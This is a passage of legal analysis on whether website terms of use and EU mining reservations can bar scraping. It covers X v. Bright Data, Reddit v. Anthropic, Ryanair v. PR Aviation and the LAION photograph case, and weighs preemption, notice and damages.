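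2. The state-law right must be equivalent to one of the exclusive rights that copyright gives an owner, which include the rights to reproduce, adapt, distribute and publicly display a work. A right is not equivalent if the claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind.

A promise to pay for a script is different in kind from copyright, because copyright does not entitle anyone to a promised fee. Courts disagree about whether the same is true of a plain promise not to copy. The person suing has to prove that the other side made the promise, which a copyright owner never has to do, but the promise forbids exactly what copyright forbids.

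The best-known argument for enforcing such promises is Easterbrook (1996), the opinion in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on CD-ROM, charging businesses more than consumers, and the consumer version's licence prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and put the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The licence was inside the box, but the software also displayed it on screen and would not run until he accepted it.

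Phone listings are facts, so ProCD's only protection for them was the licence. Judge Easterbrook accepted that the listings satisfied the first step of section 301 but held that the licence did not create a right equivalent to copyright. He reasoned that a copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only its parties and "strangers may do as they please." Someone who found the disc in the street, for example, would not be bound by the licence.

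The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms prohibited copying the lyrics. It alleged that the company LyricFind took its transcriptions and that Google displayed them in search results. Loeb & Loeb's *ML Genius Holdings, LLC v. Google LLC* (2022) notes that Genius did not claim copyright infringement, because it did not own the lyrics.

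The trial judge had concluded that Genius was trying to enforce the songwriters' right to stop unauthorized copying, according to Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses Genius Media's Suit Against Google*. The appeals court agreed. Genius's terms told visitors not "to copy, modify, sell and/or distribute" the lyrics, and copyright already gives an owner rights over those acts. The judges limited their decision to "the specific facts Genius pleaded," according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and issued it as a summary order, which does not bind later panels. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC*.

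In comparing contract with copyright, Easterbrook looked at whom a contract binds, while the Second Circuit looked at what Genius's terms prohibited. Easterbrook's answer fits a licence that a buyer had to accept on screen. It fits browsewrap less well, because terms that claim to bind every visitor to a public page leave almost no one outside the contract. The notice requirement reduces this problem. Courts have generally held that only visitors who know the terms are bound, so many people can still read and copy the page without making any promise.

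### Conflict preemption and X's users

Alsup relied on conflict preemption without choosing between these two approaches. Under this broader constitutional rule, state law gives way when enforcing it would obstruct what Congress meant a federal statute to achieve, so a claim can fail even if it survives section 301. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the ruling as one of very few to apply conflict preemption to website terms. It adds that this allowed Alsup to avoid a series of Ninth Circuit decisions refusing to find contract claims preempted under section 301.

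Alsup began with who owns the posts on X. Under X's terms, users keep the rights to their content and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X copy and display the content but not stop anyone else from doing so. X could have asked its users for ownership or an exclusive licence, but Alsup explained that this would have put at risk the legal protections that platforms have when they publish other people's material. In his view, X wanted to keep those protections and still exclude others from copying the posts, as a copyright owner can, and charge for access to them.

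He found that enforcing X's ban on scraping and selling would conflict with the Copyright Act in three ways:

- It would interfere with the rights of the people who own the posts. A photographer who shares a picture on X has not given X the power to decide who else may copy it.
- It would eliminate fair use, because X's terms required permission and payment for any copying.
- It would restrict material that Congress left free for everyone, such as user names, "likes" and very short comments.

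A state-law claim can survive a conflict with copyright law if it protects an interest unrelated to copyright. Privacy would have qualified, but X complained in its brief that scraping interfered with sales of its data. Alsup concluded that X was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" as long as it was paid.

Alsup also had to distinguish an ordinary contract between two companies. He had just pointed out that Bright Data was a sophisticated party that knew exactly what X's terms prohibited, and it seems like the kind of party that *ProCD* would hold to its promise. He answered that X had not negotiated with Bright Data but had imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, and that terms on that scale could change what the public may do with published material. This is a good reason for caution about clauses that apply to everyone. It is less clearly a reason to excuse a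 company that knew the clause and built a business on breaking it, especially since Alsup expected *Berman* to protect many ordinary visitors anyway.

The law firm Skadden (2024) warned that the ruling could significantly affect companies that use their terms to stop scraping, including scraping by AI developers. How far it applies to a newspaper is uncertain. A publisher that owns its articles is not taking control of anyone else's work, so the first of Alsup's three conflicts does not arise. An AI developer could still argue that the publisher's terms eliminate fair use and restrict the use of facts. The publisher could reply, as X could not, that it owns the copyright and is not using a contract to acquire a right it chose not to hold.

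### X's second attempt

Alsup let X ask for permission to amend its complaint and told it to "plead its best case." Its first request failed because in July 2024 he barred X's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, from the case for having previously advised Bright Data on a similar matter. X returned with new lawyers and a much more detailed complaint.

In his order of November 26 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup (2024) allowed the claims about access to go ahead. X now alleged that scrapers accounted for 3 to 5 percent of its total traffic, but 10 to 20 percent at some moments and 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site. It said they concentrated on material that ordinary users seldom open, which X had to fetch from slower and more expensive storage. X claimed that it had bought 10 to 20 percent more server capacity as a result, at a cost of over $100 million a year, and that some servers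 still failed occasionally.

Those allegations supplied the harm that had been missing. They were enough, at the complaint stage, to meet *Hamidi*'s requirement that a trespass impair the system, and they also revived the contract claim over access. Bright Data objected that buying extra servers was a cost of preventing harm, and *Hamidi* had held that such costs do not count as harm. Alsup replied that X was paying to make up for servers that no longer worked properly. He did not have to decide whether the figures were accurate.

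X also changed its account of how Bright Data accessed its site. It alleged that since July 2023 most of its content had been available only to logged-in users, and that Bright Data could not scrape on the scale it advertised without creating fake accounts. For pages that remained public, it alleged that Bright Data switched between millions of IP addresses to get around the limits on how much each visitor could see. The case that went forward was therefore partly about logged-in scraping. Alsup also let X add claims that Bright Data chose not to oppose at that stage, under the CFAA, a similar California statute, and the ban on circumventing technical controls.

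The claims about copying and selling failed again, this time for good. X had disclaimed any copyright in its users' posts and in uncreative data such as follower lists, and it argued that copyright law could not preempt claims over data that copyright did not protect. Alsup rejected this because preemption covers more material than copyright protects. He saw a state-law claim to facts that nobody can own as a clear example of conflict with copyright law.

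Alsup compared X to a historian whose manuscript combines other people's quotations, plain facts and his own writing. If a second historian copies only the quotations and facts, the first may feel cheated but has no copyright claim. He might still have a claim if the second historian broke into his study to read the manuscript. X also cited its users' privacy and the danger of selling data to anyone who asked for it, but Alsup answered that none of X's claims sought relief for those harms.

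Bright Data then accused X of monopolizing a market in public data, and in April 2025 a judge allowed most of those antitrust counterclaims to proceed, according to Law360's case timeline, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. In June the two companies told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, and the judge paused the case. MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025) also reported the agreement. A settlement would leave Alsup's two orders as one trial judge's rulings, which other courts may follow or ignore.

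### A ban on copying and a ban on automated access

Alsup's distinction between access and copying gives website owners a reason to word their terms carefully. Suppose a news site is choosing between two clauses, "You may not copy or distribute our articles" and "You may not access this site by automated means, whether or not you have an account." An AI developer receives a letter quoting the chosen clause, and its crawler then copies 50,000 open articles without logging in.

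| | Ban on copying | Ban on automated access |
|---|---|---|
| What breaks it | Saving the articles, by hand or by crawler | Any visit by a bot, even one that saves nothing |
| Matching right in copyright law | Reproduction and distribution | None |
| *ProCD* | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| *ML Genius* | Probably preempted | Probably enforceable |
| Alsup's orders in *X* | Preempted if the site does not own the content, otherwise unclear | Enforceable if the visits caused damage |

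Without the letter, the developer could argue that it never agreed to either clause. The words "whether or not you have an account" answer the argument that defeated Meta. The two clauses otherwise lead to different disputes.

If the publisher chose the first clause and sued in New York, the developer would argue that the publisher was using the contract to enforce copyright. If the judge agreed, the publisher could still sue for infringement because it owns the articles, but the developer could then plead fair use. A discussion forum would have no claim left, because its members own their posts.

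The second clause is less likely to be preempted, because copyright does not include a right to decide whether people or programs open a web page. The developer breaks its promise when the crawler sends a request, whatever happens to the text afterwards. An employee who copied the articles by hand would not break it. In the *Ticketmaster* litigation, which Alsup quoted, the judge made a similar point about a secretary copying facts from a screen.

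An access claim is weak on damages, since a slow crawler may not strain a large site. Alsup dismissed X's access claim in May because X had not shown what the visits cost it. A publisher that sells automated access could claim the fee the developer avoided. X made that argument about Bright Data's customers, and Alsup accepted it for the time being but warned that it might not survive as the facts came out.

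The lost fee also gives the developer its best reply, which is that copyright law preempts the claim. Loading a page always copies it to the visitor's machine, and a fee for automated access is valuable mostly because of the content that comes with it. If courts ask what the plaintiff is trying to protect, as the trial judge did in *ML Genius*, they may decide that some bans on access are in effect bans on copying. A site with evidence of strained servers or evaded limits can answer that more easily than one whose only complaint is that the developer did not buy a licence. Judges have differed on the question, and one has since ruled that copyright law does not preempt Reddit's claims against Anthropic.

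## Terms against an AI developer: Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, in San Francisco's state court on June 4, 2025, for training on its users' posts. The first of its five claims was breach of Reddit's User Agreement. Reddit's case had the same weakness as X's, because users own their posts. Anthropic argues that Reddit's claims are really copyright claims.

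By then Reddit was selling access to the content it accused Anthropic of scraping. Courthouse News' *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (2025) reports that Google agreed in February 2024 to pay $60 million a year for that access. TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent* puts OpenAI's deal, signed that May, at $70 million a year. Reddit alleges that Anthropic "refused to engage" over a licence.

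### What Reddit alleges

Reddit's evidence that Anthropic trained on its posts is a December 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers, including chief executive Dario Amodei. Reddit's *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand* (2025) points out that the researchers reported gains from training on Reddit comments and named more than fifty of the site's forums as having the best data. The paper is strong evidence that Anthropic used Reddit's posts but much weaker evidence that it scraped them. As Media and the Machine's *Reddit v. Anthropic* notes, the researchers cited Pushshift, a collection of Reddit data assembled by a third party. A company that downloads someone else's archive has not visited Reddit to get the posts, so its position is close to that of the person in Judge Easterbrook's example who finds a disc in the street and is not bound by the licence.

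The later allegations concern Anthropic's own crawler. In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, accused Anthropic of exploiting the site, an Anthropic spokesperson said Reddit had been "on our block list for web crawling since mid-May." Reddit alleges that this was false. According to the complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, Anthropic's bots "accessed or attempted to access" Reddit more than 100,000 times in the following months.

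The word "attempted" could matter at trial, because the bots would have copied nothing on any visit where Reddit's servers refused the request. In its later brief, Reddit dropped the word and described more than 100,000 occasions on which bots accessed its content. Anthropic might also question whether the bots were its own. PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training* reports that Anthropic's crawler had no verification system, which makes impostors hard to detect. Reddit also treats the spokesperson's statement as an admission of earlier wrongdoing. The statement implies that Anthropic had crawled Reddit before mid-May, but not that it had promised not to.

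Reddit's User Agreement prohibits commercial exploitation of its services or content, and scraping without prior written consent. It allows crawling that follows the site's robots.txt file but bans conduct that could overburden the service. Facebook's terms failed against Bright Data because Judge Chen read "your use" as meaning what account holders do while logged in. That argument would be harder to make here. The version of the agreement reproduced in Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* (2024) covers "your access to and use of" its websites, and under the agreement anyone "accessing or using" them accepts its terms.

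Reddit made four claims besides breach of contract. Judge Trina Thompson, of the federal trial court in Northern California, later held that none of the five was a copyright claim, and the right-hand column gives her reasons. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) summarize her ruling.

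| Claim | What Reddit alleges | Extra element, according to Judge Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic scraped posts and exploited them commercially without consent | The agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's servers |
| Unjust enrichment, in case there was no contract | Anthropic took for nothing what its rivals pay for | Anthropic allegedly bypassed safeguards and misrepresented its compliance |
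| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic's bots used up server capacity | The same conduct |
| Interference with contract | Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep its promises to users | The promises protect users' privacy, which is not a copyright interest |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic trespassed, interfered with contracts and made false statements about crawling | The trespass and interference, plus an alleged false claim to obey robots.txt |

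The interference claim depends on what happens when a user deletes a post. Reddit's licensees have to connect to a system that notifies them of deletions, so that they can delete their copies too. Anthropic has no such connection, and Reddit alleges that deleted posts may remain in Anthropic's data and models. McCarthy (2025), in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*, considered this Reddit's strongest claim. The claim is weak where it relies on Reddit's stated promise to impose safeguards when it licenses content, because Reddit does not break that promise when a company copies posts without a licence. Reddit would do better to rely on its broader promise to give users meaningful control over their content.

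The trespass claim is weaker. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots diminished its server capacity but, as McCarthy objects, doesn't say whether the loss was 20% or 0.00002%. Judge Alsup dismissed X's first complaint against Bright Data for a similar lack of detail. Under *Hamidi*, Reddit would have to show that the bots damaged its servers or impaired their functioning.

### To federal court and back

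A defendant can move a case from state to federal court if the claims arise under federal law. Reddit had pleaded only state-law claims, and a federal defence, even a good one, does not normally make a case removable. Anthropic therefore relied on complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal statute displaces a state-law claim so thoroughly that courts treat it as a federal claim. The Ninth Circuit has never decided whether the Copyright Act has this effect. Trial judges in the circuit have applied the two-step test from section 301 of the Act to decide whether it does.

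Anthropic moved the case to federal court on July 3, 2025. It argued that the contract, enrichment and interference claims, and parts of the unfair competition claim, were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright," as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reported. It accepted that the Copyright Act did not displace the trespass claim. Mediation failed on August 1, and Reddit asked the federal court to send the case back to state court.

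At a hearing on March 24, 2026, the two sides argued over whether a ban on scraping is different from a ban on copying. Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, argued that scraping amounts to copying, and Thompson pressed him on the point, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit's Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). The transcript shows that Anthropic's counsel agreed with Thompson that the User Agreement lets bots onto the site but does not let them scrape it, according to Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026).

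That concession could help either side. Reddit can argue that the agreement regulates how visitors behave on its property. However, if a bot is allowed to enter but not to scrape, it breaks the agreement by taking content, and Anthropic can argue that this is exactly what copyright regulates. Bans on automated access are easier to defend against preemption, but Reddit's agreement is not purely such a ban.

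Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order entered on March 30. At the first step of the test, she agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's posts are the kind of material copyright covers. At the second step, she found an extra element in every claim. She said the contract claim was about duties on "methods of access" and about conduct that could impair the service.

Her reasoning is most persuasive on interference. Alsup had said that privacy, unlike the wish to charge for other people's posts, could justify a state-law claim, and Reddit's interference claim is specifically about privacy. The unjust enrichment claim looks more vulnerable, because a company complaining that its content was used without payment sounds much like a copyright owner. A court has already dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment claim in a separate case about its posts, against the search-data company SerpApi,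 according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

Reddit's win was limited in two ways. Federal judges must reject jurisdiction if there is any doubt about it, so Thompson had to resolve a close question of preemption in Reddit's favour. Thompson also did not rule on conflict preemption, the ground on which Alsup had rejected X's claims over copying. As Reddit argued, conflict preemption is only a defence and can never move a case to federal court, so Anthropic could still raise it in the state court.

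### "Contractually bound"

In a sentence that Rijo quotes, Thompson also found that the two companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement." Out of context, the sentence looks like the first ruling that an AI developer agreed to a website's terms by crawling it.

Thompson had to decide only which court should hear the case, which meant asking what kind of right Reddit was asserting. A judge can conclude that a promise not to scrape would differ from copyright without deciding whether anyone made that promise, so she did not need to examine where Reddit put its link or who at Anthropic had seen it.

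She also had no evidence to weigh. Reddit's lawyers had told her that on a motion like theirs a judge may consider only the allegations in the complaint and the notice that moved the case to federal court. Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations, and its counsel called the contract "an allegation of a bargain" at the hearing.

Thompson used the language of proof loosely in another sentence of the order, writing that Reddit "has met its burden of proof" by demonstrating that Anthropic knowingly disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users. Anthropic had the burden on this motion because it had moved the case to federal court, and Reddit had not proved anything. Federal law generally bars appeals from orders that return a case to state court for lack of jurisdiction, so Anthropic had no ordinary way to get either sentence corrected. That is a further reason for the state judge not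 to treat them as settled.

### Four ways to show notice

If Anthropic contests the contract on the facts, Reddit will have to prove that Anthropic knew or should have known of the terms, and that it agreed to them. Reddit has four possible arguments, and each depends on a rule from an earlier case.

Reddit alleges that it prominently displayed a link to its User Agreement. In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman wrote that he looked for the link two days after Reddit sued and needed a word search to find it, at the bottom of the page's third column, below a list of popular communities. No button or notice told visitors that using the site meant agreeing to the terms. Barnes & Noble's link was easier to see and still did not bind a consumer, so Reddit would have to persuade a judge that a weaker standard applies to AI companies. Some courts outside California have bound sophisticated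 businesses without proof that they knew the terms, but McCarthy found no California court that had. Goldman thought a win for Reddit on this allegation would "completely blow up" the law on forming contracts online.

Reddit alleges that Anthropic accepted the agreement whenever "it or its agents" visited or logged on, and it names Amodei and his co-authors on the paper among those agents. Anthropic's researchers may well have Reddit accounts, and anyone who opened one may have seen the terms. But an engineer who joins Reddit for personal reasons does not sign a contract for an employer. The engineer's knowledge of the terms is more useful to Reddit, because under the rule Chen applied in *hiQ* it counts as Anthropic's if the engineer had a duty to report it. Chen's later ruling for Bright Data limits the argument, because he gave no weight to accounts that the company had not used for scraping.

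To argue that its warnings bound Anthropic, Reddit can rely on *Register.com* and *BoardFirst*, in which companies carried on after they knew the terms. Reddit alleges that it told Anthropic its scraping violated the User Agreement and that Anthropic continued. The spokesperson's reply in July 2024 also shows that Anthropic had heard Huffman's public accusation, though an accusation in the press does not necessarily tell anyone the terms. Anthropic publicly answered the warning by saying it had already stopped. If that was true, it did not accept any terms by continuing, but notice will be fairly easy to prove if Reddit's logs are right. A warning in 2024 could not have bound Anthropic when it copied posts for its 2021 paper.

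A crawler that copied all of Reddit would also have copied the User Agreement. Atkinson would count this as actual notice. The judge's remark in *Cairo* about repeated automated visits offers some support for that view, though it carries little weight as precedent. According to McCarthy, the argument that a bot's knowledge is its operator's has no precedent in California. Reddit would have a stronger argument if it could show that someone at Anthropic had read the copied pages or searched them for terms.

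The warnings are Reddit's best evidence, and they most strongly support the allegation about 100,000 visits. The larger claim, over the earlier training data, has much less support because Reddit would need to show both that Anthropic scraped the site directly and that it knew the terms at the time.

### The request to dismiss

Back in San Francisco, Anthropic filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss the claims because they would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. According to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026), Anthropic argued that Reddit "seeks to enforce rights equivalent to, but in conflict with," copyright. "Equivalent" refers to the test Thompson had applied, and "in conflict" refers to Alsup's reasoning, which she had not considered. Anthropic also argued that Reddit had not alleged necessary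 facts.

Judge Harold Kahn heard argument for nearly two hours on August 12, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Reddit argued that Anthropic had not only copied posts but also violated the platform's privacy policies and other limits on the use of users' data. Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. Rijo wrote in late September that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the complaint on the merits.

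Anthropic can argue that Reddit's interest is the same as X's. Both companies let others copy their users' posts for a fee, and Alsup counted this against X. Goldman makes a similar point, writing that "even Reddit's values have a price tag." Reddit's best reply is that its licences also require licensees to honour deletions, and that it has sued over the loss of that control, whereas X mentioned its users' privacy without bringing any claim that would protect it.

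The privacy argument directly supports the interference claim. It gives less support to a contract claim that Anthropic scraped without permission, because a company could break that term by copying posts that no user has ever wanted to delete.

### What a win would be worth

Reddit is asking for compensatory and punitive damages, Anthropic's profits, and court orders requiring Anthropic to comply with the agreement and stop using Reddit's data. It also wants Anthropic to delete every model and dataset containing Reddit content and to stop selling Claude, according to The Decoder. A breach of contract claim alone would probably win Reddit much less.

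Contract damages are meant to put the plaintiff where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Reddit claims lost licence fees, extra server costs and a weaker ability to protect its users' privacy.

**Licence fees** are the largest item and the hardest to prove. Anthropic could have kept a promise not to scrape either by buying a licence or by staying away, and if it had stayed away, Reddit would have received nothing. Reddit therefore has to show that Anthropic would have paid, and its own allegation that Anthropic refused to negotiate makes that harder. It can reply that Anthropic took something with a known market price and should pay that price. X made a similar argument before Alsup, with provisional success.

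If a court did use the price of a licence, the amount would depend mostly on when Anthropic became bound. At Google's reported rate of $60 million a year, it would be about $55 million for the eleven months between the spokesperson's statement and the lawsuit, or about $210 million counting from December 2021. Both figures are rough and probably too high. Nobody was paying that rate in 2021, and the licences also allow Google and OpenAI to show Reddit posts in their chatbots' answers.

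Reddit pays its content delivery network, the service that sends its pages to visitors, by the amount of data delivered, so each bot visit costs it a little. If each of 100,000 visits delivered a megabyte, the total would be 100 gigabytes, which would cost Reddit under $10 at typical list prices of less than ten cents a gigabyte. X had alleged a far heavier load.

**Privacy.** A platform's reduced control over deleted posts is hard to price, so it is a poor basis for damages but a good one for an injunction, which courts grant when money would not repair the harm. An order to stop crawling would be fairly ordinary, but an order to withdraw Claude would be extraordinary because Reddit's posts are only part of its training data.

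Contract damages ordinarily compensate for the plaintiff's loss rather than take away the defendant's gains. To seek Anthropic's profits, Reddit pleaded unjust enrichment in the alternative, but that claim is among the easiest to attack as essentially a copyright claim. California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract, so Reddit would need to win on trespass or interference to get them. If Reddit proved a breach but no loss, it could still recover nominal damages, as LinkedIn was entitled to do against hiQ. The $500,000 judgment in that case was an amount the two companies had agreed on.

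Some sites try to avoid these difficulties by setting the damages for a breach in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have provided that anyone who requests, views or accesses more than a million posts in 24 hours owes $15,000 per million, or 1.5 cents a post. Copying a billion posts would cost $15 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford. A scraper taking ten posts a second would collect 864,000 a day and never reach the threshold. At X's rate and with no threshold, the 100,000 visits that Reddit alleges would have cost $1,500 if each had opened one post.

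Courts enforce a sum like this, known as liquidated damages, if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to calculate, but not if it is really a penalty. In California, a business that objects has to show that the sum was unreasonable when the contract was made, while consumers get more protection. X could defend its figure by pointing to what it charges for access to its data.

A preset sum makes it easier for a site to prove the amount of its loss, but the site still has to prove that the scraper agreed to pay it. The sum may also make preemption more likely, because a fixed price per post resembles a copyright licence fee, and X charges it for posts that belong to its users. X's best answer is that the clause applies to anyone who views the posts, whether or not they keep a copy.

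## Terms and reserved rights outside the United States: Ryanair v. PR Aviation and LAION

In the American cases, sites struggled most to enforce contracts over content they did not own. Judge Alsup refused to let X use its terms to control follower lists and other facts, because copyright law leaves facts free for everyone. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, came close to the opposite rule in *Ryanair Ltd v PR Aviation BV* (2015). It held that EU database law limits contractual bans on scraping only when that law also protects the data, so it does not stop the owner of unprotected data from imposing one.

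Copyright owners in the EU, unlike those in the US, can also reserve the right to mine their works, and the reservation binds people who never agreed to it. For works online, German law requires the reservation to be machine-readable, and two Hamburg courts have disagreed about whether ordinary website terms qualify.

### Ryanair's flight data

PR Aviation ran a website where people could compare low-cost flights and book them for a commission. The company's software fetched some of its flight data from Ryanair's site, which made visitors tick a box accepting its terms. The terms allowed only private, non-commercial use and prohibited commercial "screen scraping" without a written licence. Ryanair sued in the Netherlands for breach of the terms and for infringement of its rights in the data.

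The EU's Database Directive of 1996 protects databases in two ways. Copyright covers a database if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation. A separate database right covers one whose contents took substantial investment to collect, check or present, and lets its maker stop others from extracting substantial parts. Lawful users of a protected database may still do what normal use requires and extract insubstantial parts for any purpose, and any contract term that takes those freedoms away is void.

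In 2012 the Amsterdam appeal court ruled for PR Aviation. It found that Ryanair had not shown the investment needed for the database right, and that the scraping was normal use, which Ryanair's terms could not prohibit. The Dutch Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the directive's limits on contracts apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects.

The judges held that the user freedoms in the directive do not limit contracts covering databases the directive does not protect. The directive grants those freedoms to balance the rights it gives database makers, so there is nothing to balance when a maker has no such rights. PR Aviation objected that this would give the owner of an unprotected database more freedom to write contracts than the owner of a protected one, making protection less attractive. The judges replied that protection is still valuable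 because it arises without any formality or prior contract.

A newspaper's archive probably qualifies for the database right, so under the directive its terms could not stop a lawful user from copying a few entries. That is little help to an AI developer that copies the whole archive.

In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, the Court of Justice removed one obstacle to Ryanair's contract claim and left the rest to "the applicable national law," including whether PR Aviation had made a contract at all. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma et al., 2026), a paper on the legal risks of AI training, overstates the ruling by citing it as holding that a database owner could enforce terms against scraping. When the case returned to the Netherlands, Van Peursem (2015), an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court, wrote in *Conclusie inzake Ryanair Limited tegen PR Aviation B.V* that the ruling had changed the case entirely,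 because the Amsterdam judges had wrongly assumed that Dutch law ruled out the contractual restriction.

### Contract law in Ireland and Canada

Ryanair has brought similar claims in its home courts. In *Ryanair v. Billigfluege.de* (2010), Ireland's High Court held that a German travel website was bound by a clause in Ryanair's terms sending disputes to the Irish courts, because Ryanair displayed the terms through a clearly visible link and the German company had used the site. The Irish Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in 2015. As in *Cairo*, the court decided where the case would be heard, not whether the scraping was a breach. But it treated commercial use of a site with a visible link to its terms as agreement, which the Ninth Circuit has not accepted for consumers.

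In *Century 21 Canada v. Rogers Communications* (2011), a Canadian court decided a browsewrap claim after a trial. One defendant was Zoocasa, Rogers's property search site. It had copied descriptions and photographs of homes from the website of Century 21, an estate agency whose terms prohibited this. Zoocasa continued copying after Century 21 told it about the terms.

Justice Punnett of the British Columbia Supreme Court, the province's main trial court, found that a contract existed. He held that visitors accept a site's terms by going past its first page if the site gives enough notice of the terms, lets visitors read them first and states that continuing means agreement. Zoocasa plainly had notice. The judge also counted it against Zoocasa that it was a sophisticated business with similar terms on its own site. The Ninth Circuit later refused to use that argument against the consumer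 in *Nguyen*.

Century 21 won an injunction but only C$1,000 for the breach, because it had not proved any loss. The estate agents who owned the copyright in some of the photographs and descriptions received C$32,000. Reddit, which does not own its users' posts, could face the same imbalance in California.

Canadian publishers including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024, alleging copyright infringement, circumvention of technical barriers and breach of their terms of use. OpenAI objected that an Ontario court had no authority over the dispute. In November 2025 Justice Kimmel ruled that the case could go ahead there, counting the alleged contracts among the links between the dispute and the province.

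The publishers needed only a good arguable case at that stage, so on assent the ruling carries about as much weight as Judge Thompson's remark that Anthropic was "contractually bound" to Reddit. If the contract claim reaches trial, the publishers will rely on *Century 21*, which an Ontario judge may follow but does not have to. They will still need to prove that OpenAI knew of the terms while it was copying, as Zoocasa did.

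### Reserving rights without a contract

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a rightholder can reserve the right to text and data mining whether or not the user has agreed to any terms. The directive defines such mining broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Article 4 requires member states to let anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right in an appropriate manner. Copying a work despite a valid reservation is copyright infringement unless another exception applies.

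A publisher therefore has to show that it made its reservation in the right form, not that a crawler's operator saw or accepted it. For works available online, the directive gives machine-readable means as the example of an appropriate manner. A recital, part of the directive's introductory text, lists a website's terms and conditions among those means. Germany's version of the rule makes a reservation for online works effective only if it is machine-readable.

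Research organisations have their own exception, in Article 3, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. The directive also makes contract terms that contradict this exception unenforceable. That rule does not cover the general exception in Article 4, so a contract can forbid a commercial developer to mine a work even if the rightholder has not validly reserved its rights, provided the developer agreed to the contract.

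| | Contract terms | Reservation under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it binding | The visitor's agreement | The rightholder's declaration, in a suitable form |
| Who can rely on it | A site that has a contract with the visitor | Holders of copyright and related rights |
| What it can cover | Anything on the page, including facts | Protected works and databases |
| Effect on research organisations | Cannot take away their right to mine | None |
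| Claim against someone who ignores it | Breach of contract | Copyright infringement |

### The photograph in LAION's dataset

LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset that developers can use to train image generators. It lists 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. To build it in the second half of 2021, LAION took links and descriptions from Common Crawl, downloaded the images and used software to discard those that did not match their descriptions.

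LAION downloaded one of the images, a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from a stock photo agency's website. Since at least January 2021, a page on the site had prohibited the use of "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content for any purpose, including scraping and indexing. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement and argued that this clause was a valid reservation of rights. He did not claim that LAION had agreed to it.

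He lost in LG Hamburg's *Urteil vom 27.09.2024* (2024) because the regional court held that LAION had made the copy for scientific research. The court nevertheless discussed the general mining exception at length and doubted that LAION could rely on it.

The judges treated the preview of the photograph as lawfully accessible despite the agency's clause, because the agency had put it on the open web, and Kneschke did not dispute this. In Germany, then, a ban on bots in a site's terms can take effect as a reservation of rights even though access to the page remains lawful.

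LAION argued that only Kneschke could reserve his rights, and that he had said in an email that he lacked the expertise and money to do so. The judges thought the agency could probably reserve them for him. He had given it a non-exclusive licence that it could pass on to customers, which made it a rightholder too, and in practice the agency decided who could use the picture. The appeal court later agreed that the agency's reservation counted as his.

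This reasoning could help platforms in the EU. X and Reddit also hold non-exclusive licences to their users' posts, which counted against X in Judge Alsup's ruling. If such a licence is enough to make a valid reservation, a platform could reserve mining rights for millions of users at once. The claims would belong to the users, since the platform would still not own the posts. But a court might distinguish a photographer who hires an agency to sell his pictures from a person who posts a comment on a forum.

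LAION also objected that the clause did not mention data mining and was older than the German mining rule, which took effect in June 2021. The regional court rejected both points. It reasoned that a reservation must be explicit about what it covers, that a ban on all automated access was clear enough, and that whoever wrote the ban did not need to have a particular statute in mind.

### Can a machine read ordinary language?

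German legislators wanted crawlers to be able to check for reservations automatically, so the regional court read "machine-readable" as "understandable by a machine." LAION argued that this required some form of code, or at least a keyword such as "data mining," and most legal commentators also thought ordinary language was not enough. The court leaned toward accepting ordinary language, reasoning that whether a machine can understand a sentence depends on the technology available when the copying took place.

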